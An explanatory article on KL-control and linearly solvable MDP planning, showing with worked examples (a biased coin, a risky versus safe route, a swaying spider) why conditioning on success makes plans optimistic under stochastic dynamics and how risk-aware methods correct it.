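# Why KL-control planning is optimistic under stochastic dynamics, and how risk-aware planners correct it

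## What is KL control?

KL control is a method for planning under uncertainty. The planner starts from a default distribution over futures, which describes how a system would behave without intervention, and shifts probability towards the futures that earn more reward. The best plan is the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus a multiple of its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the default, a measure of how far the distribution has moved.

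Emanuel Todorov set out the version for discrete states in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* in 2006. Engineers soon applied it and its close relatives to robots and animated characters, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) report in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*. Most of the appeal is computational, since a problem that normally requires a search over actions becomes a set of linear equations. This simplification assumes that the planner can choose the whole distribution over next states, subject to a penalty. When the environment controls part of that randomness, the same equations give plans that depend on lucky outcomes, and an agent that follows them may accept gambles that a planner maximising expected reward would refuse.

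### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance that the action leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a machine that wears out. The machine's state is a number from 1 to 100, and a higher number means it is more broken and costs more to run. If the owner does nothing, the machine stays as it is or gets worse by up to eight points with probability 0.9, and improves a little with probability 0.1. At each of 50 steps, the owner can pay for repairs, and larger payments make improvement more likely.

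The owner could follow a fixed plan, writing down all 50 payments in advance, or adopt a policy, a rule that gives the payment for each condition the machine might be in. If the machine's decay were perfectly predictable, the two would do equally well. When decay is random, the policy can do better because it can respond to what has happened.

The owner can face two kinds of uncertainty. Even an owner who knows every probability above cannot tell whether the machine will be worse tomorrow. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the model of the world is fully known. An owner who did not know whether the chance of decay was 0.9 or 0.6 would also face epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and could reduce it by watching the machine for some weeks. The basic MDP contains only aleatoric uncertainty. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler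 Control Cost* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2014) explains that the basic MDP takes the transition probabilities and costs as known in advance, and that when neither is known, people turn to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from experience.

To solve an MDP, a planner computes the value $V(s)$ of each state, meaning the expected total reward from that state onwards under the best policy. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

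$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

The maximum over actions generally has no closed-form solution, so the planner has to try the actions in every state, update the values, and repeat until the values stop changing.

### The price of changing a distribution

For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

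The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, and KL control puts the plan first and the default second. If the default is a fair coin, raising the chance of heads to 0.6 gives a divergence of only 0.02 nats, while making heads certain gives $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the plan gives any probability to an outcome that the default rules out, the divergence is infinite.

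A KL-control planner subtracts $\lambda$ units of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the default behavior, where the temperature $\lambda$ is positive. A higher temperature keeps the plan closer to the default, while a lower one gives reward more influence. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) illustrates this with two hunters on a five-by-five grid who wander at random by default. A hunter can catch a hare alone, for a reward of 2, but catching a stag, for a reward of 10, requires both hunters. At $\lambda=10$ each hunter heads for a hare, while at $\lambda=0.1$ they meet at the stag.

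### Linearly solvable problems

In Todorov's linearly solvable MDP (LMDP), the controller picks the probabilities of the next state directly instead of choosing from a list of actions. Guan and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP with finitely many actions offers only finitely many next-state distributions in each state, whereas an LMDP does not limit the controller to a finite set.

The default in an LMDP is the passive dynamics $P(s'|s)$, which describe how the state moves when the controller does nothing. For a cart balancing a pole they might be the physics with the motor switched off, and for movement on a grid they might be a random walk, two examples from Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*. If the controller chooses the distribution $u(\cdot|s)$ in state $s$, the net reward for the step is

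$$R(s)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot|s)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Without the KL penalty, the control problem would be trivial. Dvijotham and Todorov observe that an unrestricted controller would put all the probability on the best next state. The penalty also rules out impossible jumps, such as a leap straight to a distant goal, because it is infinite for them. In 2006, Todorov interpreted the KL term as an expected payment. The controller pays $\lambda\log(u/P)$ for whichever next state occurs, or collects money if that amount is negative. The KL term is the average payment it expects before the transition happens.

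The solution takes a few lines of algebra. They follow the version in Jonsson and Gómez (2016), in *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, who work with rewards and a temperature where Todorov works with costs. The Bellman equation for an LMDP is

$$V(s)=R(s)+\max_u\sum_{s'}u(s'|s)\Big[V(s')-\lambda\log\frac{u(s'|s)}{P(s'|s)}\Big]$$

Now define the desirability of a state as its exponentiated value, $z(s)=\exp(V(s)/\lambda)$. It is always positive, and it grows with the value. Because $V(s')=\lambda\log z(s')$, the square bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

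$$-\lambda\log\frac{u(s'|s)}{P(s'|s)\,z(s')}$$

Averaged over $u$, this looks like a KL divergence between $u$ and the product $P z$, except that the product does not sum to one. Let $G(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)z(s')$ be its sum. Dividing the product by $G(s)$, and compensating outside the logarithm, gives

$$V(s)=R(s)+\lambda\log G(s)-\lambda\min_u\mathrm{KL}\Big(u(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{P(\cdot|s)\,z(\cdot)}{G(s)}\Big)$$

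The controller's choice now appears only inside the divergence, whose smallest possible value is zero, and it reaches zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. So the optimal choice is

$$u^*(s'|s)=\frac{P(s'|s)\,z(s')}{G(s)}$$

In words, it is the passive probability times the desirability, renormalised. With this choice the divergence vanishes, and exponentiating what remains gives

$$z(s)=e^{R(s)/\lambda}\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)\,z(s')$$

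This is the linear Bellman equation, in which the maximum no longer appears. The desirability of a terminal state follows directly from its final reward, and the desirability of every other state is a weighted sum of the desirabilities of its possible next states, with weights the planner knows beforehand.

### What linearity buys

Standard software can solve linear equations, and Todorov equates the work to half a step of policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. He used the method to find the shortest path from each router to a given destination on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers. It ran about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same problem, and rounding its answers down to whole numbers gave every path length exactly. In a simulation of driving a car over a hill, it converged ten times faster than policy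 iteration and a hundred times faster than value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation.

Linearity also lets solutions be combined. If two tasks share their passive dynamics and differ only in their final rewards, a weighted sum of their desirabilities is the exact desirability for a third task, whose exponentiated final rewards are the same weighted sum of theirs. Ordinary value functions do not add up in this way. Saxe and colleagues used this property to make a simulated two-jointed arm reach for a rectangular region using only solutions for reaching single points, with no further training.

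Most problems are not LMDPs, but a planner can often convert them. For the wearing machine, Todorov looked for passive dynamics and running costs that would give each level of repair its true probabilities and cost. He solved the resulting LMDP, then replaced each optimal distribution with the nearest available level of repair. This policy was 0.9% worse than the true optimum, compared with 64% for a random policy. He had no general bound on the error.

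In a similar experiment on a grid with random costs, where each action reached its intended square only 80% of the time, Todorov found that costs were lower in the LMDP than in the original problem it was converted from. He explained that this was to be expected because the control space is larger. The LMDP's controller could change the transition probabilities in ways that no action in the original problem could. The two sets of costs still correlated almost perfectly, so the discrepancy hardly mattered on that grid, but the algebra doesn't guarantee such a close correlation in general.

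### One coin by hand

An example with one non-terminal state illustrates the solution. From this starting state, the passive dynamics lead with equal probability to one of two terminal states, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 3 (rewards of 0 and −3). The starting state has a cost of 0, and $\lambda=1$.

The desirabilities of the terminal states are $e^0=1$ and $e^{-3}\approx0.050$. Their average under the fair coin is about 0.525, which is the desirability of the starting state. The optimal cost is the negative logarithm of this average, about 0.645. The planned probability of the good outcome is $0.5\times1/0.525$, or about 0.95. Without control, the expected cost is 1.5.

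| What the controller does | Chance of good outcome | Expected terminal cost | KL price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin alone | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |
| Biases it optimally | 0.953 | 0.142 | 0.502 | 0.645 |
| Forces the good outcome | 1.000 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

(The figures in the middle row add up before rounding.) The planner could make the good outcome certain, but the last few percentage points of probability would add more control cost than they save in expected outcome cost. Todorov's coin example has costs of 0 and 1, which justify less interference, so the best plan leaves a 27% chance of the worse side. Similarly, with costs of 0 and 3, raising the temperature to $\lambda=3$ lowers the planned chance of the good outcome to 0.73 and raises the optimal cost to 1.14.

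If the controller really can load the coin at this control cost, then 0.645 is the average total of terminal and control costs over many tosses, so it is not optimistic. Dvijotham and Todorov accordingly treat the LMDP as risk-neutral, meaning that the value of a gamble is its expected reward. They place it on the boundary between families of risk-averse and risk-seeking problems.

### The same answer from Bayes' rule

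The coin has a second solution in which nobody controls anything. Suppose that someone tosses the fair coin out of sight and that an event called "success" may follow. After the good outcome success is certain, and after the bad one it has probability $e^{-3}$, about 0.05. An observer learns only that success occurred. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed well is

$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times e^{-3}}\approx0.95$$

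The denominator, 0.525, is the probability of success before the toss, and its negative logarithm is 0.645. Both numbers match those of the controller.

The match holds for every LMDP. Kappen and colleagues derive it by treating the plan as one distribution over whole trajectories, $\tau$, instead of working state by state. The optimum is

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t R(s_t)\Big)$$

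where $P(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the passive dynamics and $Z$ makes the total equal one. The optimal cost is $-\lambda\log Z$. This is a posterior distribution, with the passive dynamics as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, makes the likelihood concrete by adding to each time step a yes-or-no variable for whether that step was "optimal", which is true with a probability equal to the exponentiated reward. (For this to be a probability no reward may exceed zero, but subtracting a constant from all of them changes nothing about the plan.) Conditioning on every step being optimal then gives the formula above. Desirability acquires a meaning too: it is the probability that all will go well from this state onwards if the system follows its default. The linear Bellman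 equation is the standard backward pass by which inference algorithms compute such probabilities.

In practice, this lets planners use approximate inference methods on problems too large to solve exactly. For the stag hunt, Kappen and colleagues used belief propagation, which passes local messages around a network of variables, to plan for ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares. Their formulation also includes path-integral control, an older method for continuous systems, in the limit of continuous time and Gaussian noise.

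This general approach, called planning as inference, is older than KL control. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated an agent's actions as hidden variables with a prior distribution and computed their posterior given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that the number of steps had to be fixed arbitrarily and that the most probable action sequence does not maximise expected reward.

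Their own method also conditions on a good result, but it makes the probability of the reward event proportional to the reward itself, not its exponential. It also treats the length of the episode as unknown, with shorter episodes more probable, so the probability of the event is proportional to the policy's expected discounted reward. The algorithm infers which actions would explain the event under the current policy, changes the policy accordingly, and repeats. It never changes the transition probabilities. With exact inference, the procedure is equivalent to policy iteration, so it maximises ordinary expected reward. Conditioning on success can therefore lead to different plans, depending on what the planner is allowed to revise.

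### Transitions or actions

In an MDP, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is a mixture, $\sum_a \pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy. Kappen and colleagues note that Toussaint and Storkey optimise $\pi$, whereas KL control optimises that probability itself, as a single quantity.

Writing the KL divergence over actions and next states together shows what this means for the price. Let $\pi_0$ be a default policy and $P(s'|s,a)$ the true model of the environment, and let the plan consist of a policy $\pi$ and transition probabilities $q(s'|s,a)$. In each state the divergence splits into two parts:

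$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

The divergence between policies penalizes departing from the default policy, which an agent can always do if it accepts the penalty. The divergence between $q$ and $P$ penalizes a plan in which the environment responds to actions differently than it really does, and the agent can't bring that about no matter how large a penalty it accepts. A planner with a KL penalty over actions alone sets $q=P$, so the second divergence is zero. A planner with a KL penalty over state transitions leaves $q$ free, so conditioning on success changes $q$ as well as the policy.

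The distinction often doesn't matter. If every action has only one possible result, as when a hunter steps to a neighbouring square, choosing probabilities for the next state is the same as choosing probabilities for the action. Jonsson and Gómez read the LMDP this way, treating the controlled distribution as a stochastic policy over deterministic actions, so all the randomness comes from the agent. If the default in this setting is uniform, minimising the KL divergence from it means maximising entropy, and the problem becomes a maximum-entropy one, as *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) points out.

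With real noise in the environment, the LMDP needs a much stronger condition: the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. In 2009, Todorov listed this among the limits of his framework and considered it more serious than the requirement that the control cost be a KL divergence, because it excludes disturbances that the controls cannot counteract. A robot whose motors push it along the same axis as the wind may satisfy the condition, but a gambler does not.

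Suppose that nobody can load the coin with costs of 0 and 3, and that the agent can only decide whether to play. Each toss still costs 1.5 on average, and the agent cannot reduce that average. The linear Bellman equation still gives 0.645, because it contains only the passive probabilities and the rewards, with no term for whether anyone can change those probabilities.

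## Why does the plan assume good luck?

KL-control planning assumes success and infers what must have happened to produce it. The answer includes both good decisions and good luck. For example, if a gambler leaves a casino richer, we can infer that the gambler probably bet sensibly and probably got good cards. This is a sound explanation of the past, but it fails as a plan for the next visit because the gambler can choose the bets but not the cards.

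### What conditioning does to the transitions

Bayes' rule shows exactly where the luck enters. The desirability $z(s)$ is again the probability that every remaining step succeeds under the default policy $\pi_0$. Let $z(s,a)$ be the same probability when the agent takes action $a$ first. The two satisfy

$$z(s,a)=e^{R(s,a)/\lambda}\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,z(s'),\qquad z(s)=\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,z(s,a)$$

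Given that all the remaining steps succeeded, Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of the action and of the state that followed it:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,\frac{z(s,a)}{z(s)},\qquad q^*(s'|s,a)=P(s'|s,a)\,\frac{z(s')}{\sum_{s''}P(s''|s,a)\,z(s'')}$$

Both formulas multiply an original probability by a desirability, as the LMDP solution does. The current reward does not depend on the next state, so it cancels out of the formula for $q^*$.

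The tilted transition $q^*$ matches the true transition when the action has only one possible outcome, or when all its possible outcomes are equally desirable. Otherwise, it shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones.

*Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2021) derives versions of both formulas for very long horizons, using methods from the physics of rare events. It adds a state that the agent can never leave. At each step the agent survives with probability $e^{R/\lambda}$ and otherwise falls into this state, so conditioning on success means looking only at the survivors. Dangerous steps turn out well more often among survivors than among all agents who attempt them. The formulas solve what Arriojas and colleagues call the unconstrained problem, in which the agent controls the transitions as well as its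 policy.

### The exponential backup

Taking logarithms turns desirabilities back into values. With $V(s)=\lambda\log z(s)$ and $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log z(s,a)$, the equation for $z(s,a)$ becomes

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\exp(V(s')/\lambda)\big]$$

A backup is a rule that carries the values of later states back to the action that leads to them. Rawat (2026) gives the KL-control backup in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. A planner that maximises expected reward uses $R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ instead.

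The exponential backup never falls below the expected-value backup. Since the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(V/\lambda)\big]\;\ge\;\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[V]/\lambda\big)$$

Taking the logarithm of both sides and multiplying by the positive number $\lambda$ gives $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(V/\lambda)]\ge\mathbb{E}[V]$. The two sides are equal only when every possible next state has the same value.

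The size of the gap follows from substituting the tilted transition into the definition of KL divergence:

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(V/\lambda)\big]-\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q^*)$$

So the planner overestimates the value of a gamble by the temperature times the divergence between the true and tilted transitions.

A simple bound shows how little the bad outcomes count. If the best next state has value $V_{\max}$ and probability $p$, the average of the exponentials is at least $p\exp(V_{\max}/\lambda)$, and therefore

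$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(V/\lambda)\big]\;\ge\;V_{\max}-\lambda\log\frac1p$$

The other outcomes do not appear in this bound. At $\lambda=0.25$, an even chance of winning 1 has a value of about 0.83 whether the alternative is losing 1 or losing 100, although the average result falls from 0 to −49.5.

### Levine's diagnosis and earlier warnings

In the standard statement of the problem, from Levine's 2018 tutorial, a single next state with a very high value can dominate the exponential backup, even if other outcomes are likely and extremely bad. Levine warns that an agent might therefore take extreme risks for any non-zero chance of a high reward. The bound above qualifies this slightly, since a smaller chance lowers the value, but only logarithmically. At $\lambda=0.25$, a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome has a value at most 3.5 units of reward below that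 of the best outcome itself.

Levine attributes the behaviour to the planner's implicit assumption that the agent can change the transitions by incurring the penalty. The plan is reasonable for such an imaginary agent, which would use even a little of this power to remove rare disasters from risky actions. Levine removes this assumption by holding the transition model fixed.

Later accounts mostly repeat this diagnosis. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) refer to "risk-taking optimistic policies" in *Bayesian inference approach for entropy regularized reinforcement learning with stochastic dynamics*. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) credit Levine and use "optimistic inference" for posteriors that assume favourable outcomes whatever the agent does. Rawat calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the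 model, not a feature".

Two papers from 2010 had already identified parts of the problem. In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) asked whether any real policy could produce the distribution that KL control returns. In their one-step counterexample, the next position is the sum of the current position, the control and Gaussian noise, and the cost grows with the square of the distance from zero.

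For example, suppose the noise has variance 1, the reward is $-x^2/2$, and $\lambda=1$. Multiplying the noise distribution by the exponentiated reward gives a Gaussian with variance 1/2. The agent can shift the noise distribution by choosing its control or widen it by randomizing that choice, but no policy can reduce its variance below 1. Kappen and colleagues had claimed that KL control applied to systems of this kind, but Rawlik and colleagues disputed this for discrete time.

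Rawlik and colleagues also observed that the policy most likely to succeed does not necessarily have the lowest expected cost. By Jensen's inequality, the negative log probability of success (at $\lambda=1$) is only a lower bound on the expected cost. The inequality is reversed in their paper, but their conclusion still holds.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) addresses the problem in inverse optimal control, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. An earlier method handled random environments by summing over future states, weighting each possible future by its probability and its exponentiated reward, much as $z(s,a)$ does. Ziebart and colleagues objected that a model that conditions on the whole future ignores causality. An agent learns how a random event turns out only after it has acted, so the outcome cannot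 influence the action.

Methods that maximise the entropy of whole trajectories have a related fault, because they credit the agent with the environment's randomness. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this credit "bonus entropy" and explains that it can lead a policy into regions just because they are unpredictable.

### Two routes to the same reward

Ziebart's 2010 thesis illustrates the problem with a choice of paths. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) simplifies it to a long, sure path to a goal and a shortcut that may end in a low reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from human feedback, turns this choice into a test called RiskyPath. The shortcut is equally likely to lead to the goal, with a reward of 1, or to a state with a reward of −100. An algorithm that mishandles random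 transitions may wrongly infer from an agent's behaviour that the agent's reward favours the shortcut.

A version with more moves makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In every state the agent has four possible moves, and the default policy picks each with probability 1/4. Moves always work as intended. Two routes lead from the start:

- The risky route takes two exact moves, followed by a fair coin toss that the agent cannot influence. The route ends at +1 or −1.
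- The safe route takes four exact moves and always ends at +1.

There are no other rewards, $\lambda=0.25$, and the comparison includes only these two paths. The safe route earns 1 and the risky route earns 0 on average, so a planner that maximises expected reward takes the safe route.

Exact inference gives a different answer. Its value for the coin toss is

$$0.25\,\log\!\Big(\tfrac12e^{4}+\tfrac12e^{-4}\Big)\approx0.83$$

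and its tilted probability for the good outcome is

$$\frac{\tfrac12e^{4}}{\tfrac12e^{4}+\tfrac12e^{-4}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}}\approx0.9997$$

The posterior weight of a route is the probability that the default policy follows it, multiplied by the average exponentiated reward at the end.

| | Risky route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 0 | 1 |
| Value after the last move, by exact inference | 0.83 | 1 |
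| Chance that the default policy follows the route | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| Average exponentiated reward | 27.3 | 54.6 |
| Posterior weight | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| Share of the plan | 89% | 11% |

The planner prefers the risky route by 8 to 1.

### The same price for choices and luck

We can explain the 8 by counting in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, or $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. An exact move selects one of four options, which takes two bits, and a lucky toss takes one. The risky route therefore needs four bits of choice and one of luck, five in all, while the safe route needs eight bits of choice. The difference is three bits, and $2^3=8$.

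At $\lambda=0.25$, the objective subtracts 0.35 units of reward for each exact move and 0.17 for the lucky toss. The planner therefore prefers the risky route, which avoids a penalty of 0.69 for two extra moves and adds only 0.17 for the toss. But the agent has no control over how the toss lands, whereas it can make the extra moves whenever it chooses.

The formula for a trajectory's probability hides this difference because it multiplies action and transition probabilities together. The *Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* moves the transition probabilities into the exponent, where their logarithms are added to the reward. The agent then appears able to get the transition it wants by accepting a "log cost".

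*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) puts separate weights on two KL penalties, one for changing the policy and one for changing the transitions, which amounts to assuming luck. Exact conditioning on success is the special case in which the weights are equal. For a random environment, Bhole and colleagues find that this is also the case in which the Bellman equation becomes linear and solutions to different tasks can be added together. The computational advantages of KL control thus depend on penalizing both changes equally. A planner that penalizes changes to the transitions more heavily stays closer to the true model, but its Bellman equation is no longer linear.

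### Optimism about chance, pessimism about choice

"Optimism" is a loose name for three separate effects in this example, which do not all act in the same direction.

The planner values the toss at 0.83, although its mean is 0. It uses this inflated value to compare routes, which can change what the agent does.

The posterior also misstates what will happen after the agent has chosen. It gives the bad outcome a probability of about 3 in 10,000, when the true probability is one half. An agent that used the posterior to decide whether to prepare for a loss would probably not prepare. The expected reward under these tilted probabilities is 0.999, higher even than the inflated value of 0.83, because that value includes a KL penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities.

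The planner is too pessimistic about the agent's later actions. It computes desirability under the default policy, so it judges the first move as if the agent would choose all its later moves at random. After one move along the safe route, it gives the agent only a 1 in 64 chance of completing the route. In fact the agent will complete it, because in each new state it conditions on success again and chooses the correct next move with certainty.

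This pessimism makes the safe route look much worse than it is. After the charges for four moves its value is −0.39, although an agent that follows it collects a reward of 1. The value of the starting state, with both routes included, is only 0.16. The planner is too optimistic about the coin and still expects less from the whole problem than the agent could easily get. (If exact moves really cost effort, as motor commands do, then the charge is a genuine expense and the low value is correct. Here the default policy is just a starting point for the calculation.)

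In these units, correcting either error would switch the choice to the safe route. If moves carried no penalty, the risky route would be worth 0.83 and the safe route 1. If moves carried the usual penalty but the toss were valued at its true mean, the risky route would be worth −0.69 and the safe route −0.39.

Repeating the inference removes the pessimism but leaves the value inflated. Suppose the planner adopts its posterior policy as the new default and conditions on success again. An agent that has started along a route now follows it to the end with certainty, so its length no longer affects the choice. Only the coin still matters, and it halves the odds in favour of the risky route at each repetition, from 8 to 1 down to 4 to 1, then 2 to 1, then even. Eventually the planner almost always takes the safe route.

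It is still not risk-neutral, however. Bhole and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lefebvre that iterations of this kind converge to the policy of a risk-seeking controller, whose objective contains the exponentiated cost. In the example, such a controller still values the toss at 0.83, so it would turn down a sure reward of 0.8 to take the toss.

### When only success counts

The exponential can make it hard to see which error causes the 8-to-1 preference. A simpler test replaces the rewards with success and failure. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes tilting trajectories by their exponentiated reward from conditioning on an event that either happened or did not.

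Let the +1 ending count as success and everything else as failure, including any departure from the two routes. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{success}\,|\,s,a)}{\Pr(\text{success}\,|\,s)}$$

where both probabilities of success use the true transitions and assume that the agent follows the default policy afterwards. After the first move on the risky route, the agent still needs one exact move and a lucky toss, so its chance of success is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac18$. After the first move on the safe route it needs three more exact moves, for a chance of $\tfrac1{64}$. The first moves are equally likely by default, so the planner again prefers the risky route by 8 to 1.

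The calculation uses the coin's true probability of one half, which counts against the risky route. The planner prefers that route only because the safe one is longer, so the default policy is 16 times less likely to complete it. If the planner accounted for the agent's ability to follow either route reliably, it would compare a success probability of 1/2 with one of 1 and favour the safe route by 2 to 1.

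Conditioning on success still tilts the transition probabilities. The risky route succeeds only if the coin lands well, so given success on that route, the posterior probability of a good toss is exactly 1. That would be a terrible forecast, but it does not affect the choice of action, which depends only on the actual success probabilities. A planner can therefore be badly wrong about the coin without having overrated the gamble when it chose.

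The original rewards give almost the same odds because they are almost a success test themselves. Subtracting 1 from both, so that neither exceeds zero, turns +1 into a success probability of 1 and −1 into one of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. The value of 0.83 appears only when we convert the gamble's success probability of about one half back into reward, since $1+0.25\log\tfrac12\approx0.83$. This value is near +1 because one half, though midway between failure and success as a probability, is very close to success on a logarithmic scale.

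The conversion matters once some rewards fall between the best and the worst. Suppose that a third route also takes two exact moves and ends at a sure reward of 0. It has the same length and expected reward as the risky route, so a risk-neutral planner would be indifferent. Exact inference at $\lambda=0.25$ gives the sure reward an exponentiated value of 1 and the risky route an average of 27.3, so it favors the risky route by 27 to 1. Since the routes are equally long, this preference comes from the exponential, which turns a reward of 0 into a success probability of only $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, and so treats a middling result as nearly a failure.

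## When does the optimism do harm, and how much?

A KL-control plan is sound if some real policy can produce it and the agent actually incurs the KL penalty. Otherwise the plan relies on luck, and the harm depends on how widely the rewards vary relative to the temperature and on how many exact moves a gamble saves.

### Plans that an agent can carry out

Rawlik and colleagues wrote the first requirement as an equation. If $u^*(s'|s)$ is the distribution over next states that KL control returns, the agent needs a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

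$$u^*(s'|s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

in every state. Such a policy exists when moves always work as intended. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret KL control in this way. They model a decision-maker for whom searching for a better option is costly, and KL control is the special case in which every random variable is an action. The randomness in the plan then reflects the agent's limited search, and the environment itself may be deterministic.

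An agent that can set the transition probabilities directly, like the controller that loads a coin, can also carry out the plan, but the plan is optimal for it only if the KL penalty matches the real cost.

The controller cannot make transitions that are impossible under the passive dynamics, and this restriction matters more in some systems than in others. *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (Nishi, James and colleagues, 2017) points out that systems with Gaussian noise satisfy the restriction automatically, but that the controller cannot change anything when the passive dynamics are deterministic.

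### Steering against noise

Many machines fall between these cases, because noise pushes them around while a controller pushes back. Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied systems of the form

$$dx=b(x,t)\,dt+B\,u\,dt+d\xi$$

Here $b$ is the drift without control, $u$ is the control, the matrix $B$ determines which directions the control can push in, and $d\xi$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\nu\,dt$. The controller minimises the ordinary expected total of a control cost, $\tfrac12u^\top Ru$ per unit of time, and a cost that depends on the state. This method is called path-integral control.

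No KL divergence appears in the problem. Yet the same exponential change of variables as in an LMDP makes its Bellman equation linear, provided that

$$\nu=\lambda\,BR^{-1}B^\top$$

The condition requires noise and control to act in the same directions, and control to be penalized less where noise is stronger. If a motor accelerates an object, for example, noise may disturb the object's velocity but must not shift its position directly. When the state has one dimension, some $\lambda$ always satisfies the condition, but the noise and the control penalty determine its value, so the designer cannot choose it freely.

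The method works because the KL divergence in such a system measures effort. Take one dimension with $B=1$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the change in position has variance $\sigma^2\Delta t$ with or without control, and the control only moves the mean by $u\,\Delta t$. For two Gaussians with equal variances, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, which here equals $u^2\Delta t/(2\sigma^2)$. Nishi and colleagues use this step-by-step version. Girsanov's theorem extends it to continuous time by giving the ratio between a path's probability with control and its probability without. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the controlled paths gives

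$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{p_u}\Big[\int\frac{u_t^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt\Big]$$

The matching condition sets $\lambda=\sigma^2R$, so $\lambda$ times this divergence equals the expected control cost, $\tfrac12\int Ru^2\,dt$. A planner that subtracts the KL penalty is therefore subtracting an actual control cost, and its plan is risk-neutral.

Continuous time also changes the counterexample from Rawlik and colleagues, in which KL control planned for a final variance of 1/2 that no policy could achieve because the noise came after the agent's only action. In the continuous-time version, the reward and temperature are the same, but the noise, with a total variance of 1, arrives gradually over one unit of time while the agent steers from $x=0$. A formula in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen, 2012) gives the optimal control as $-x/(2-t)$, which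 produces a final variance of exactly 1/2. The expected final cost is 0.25 and the expected effort cost is 0.10, which add up to the 0.35 that KL control predicts. The prediction is therefore accurate if the agent can respond to the noise as it arrives, but optimistic if the agent must act beforehand, because the lowest achievable expected total is then 0.5.

Kappen illustrates the method with a spider that can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter, so the spider takes it when sober, but when drunk it sways at random and could easily fall in, so its optimal path goes around the lake. In the two-route example, exact inference prefers the short, risky route, but here the same kind of exponential average favours the long, safe one. Staying on the bridge would require constant correction, and the spider's plan accounts for that effort.

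The spider still relies on luck to some extent. Far from the lake, it does not steer towards either route, since its swaying may take it to one side anyway. This is sensible because it can correct its course later, whereas a gambler can do nothing once the coin has landed.

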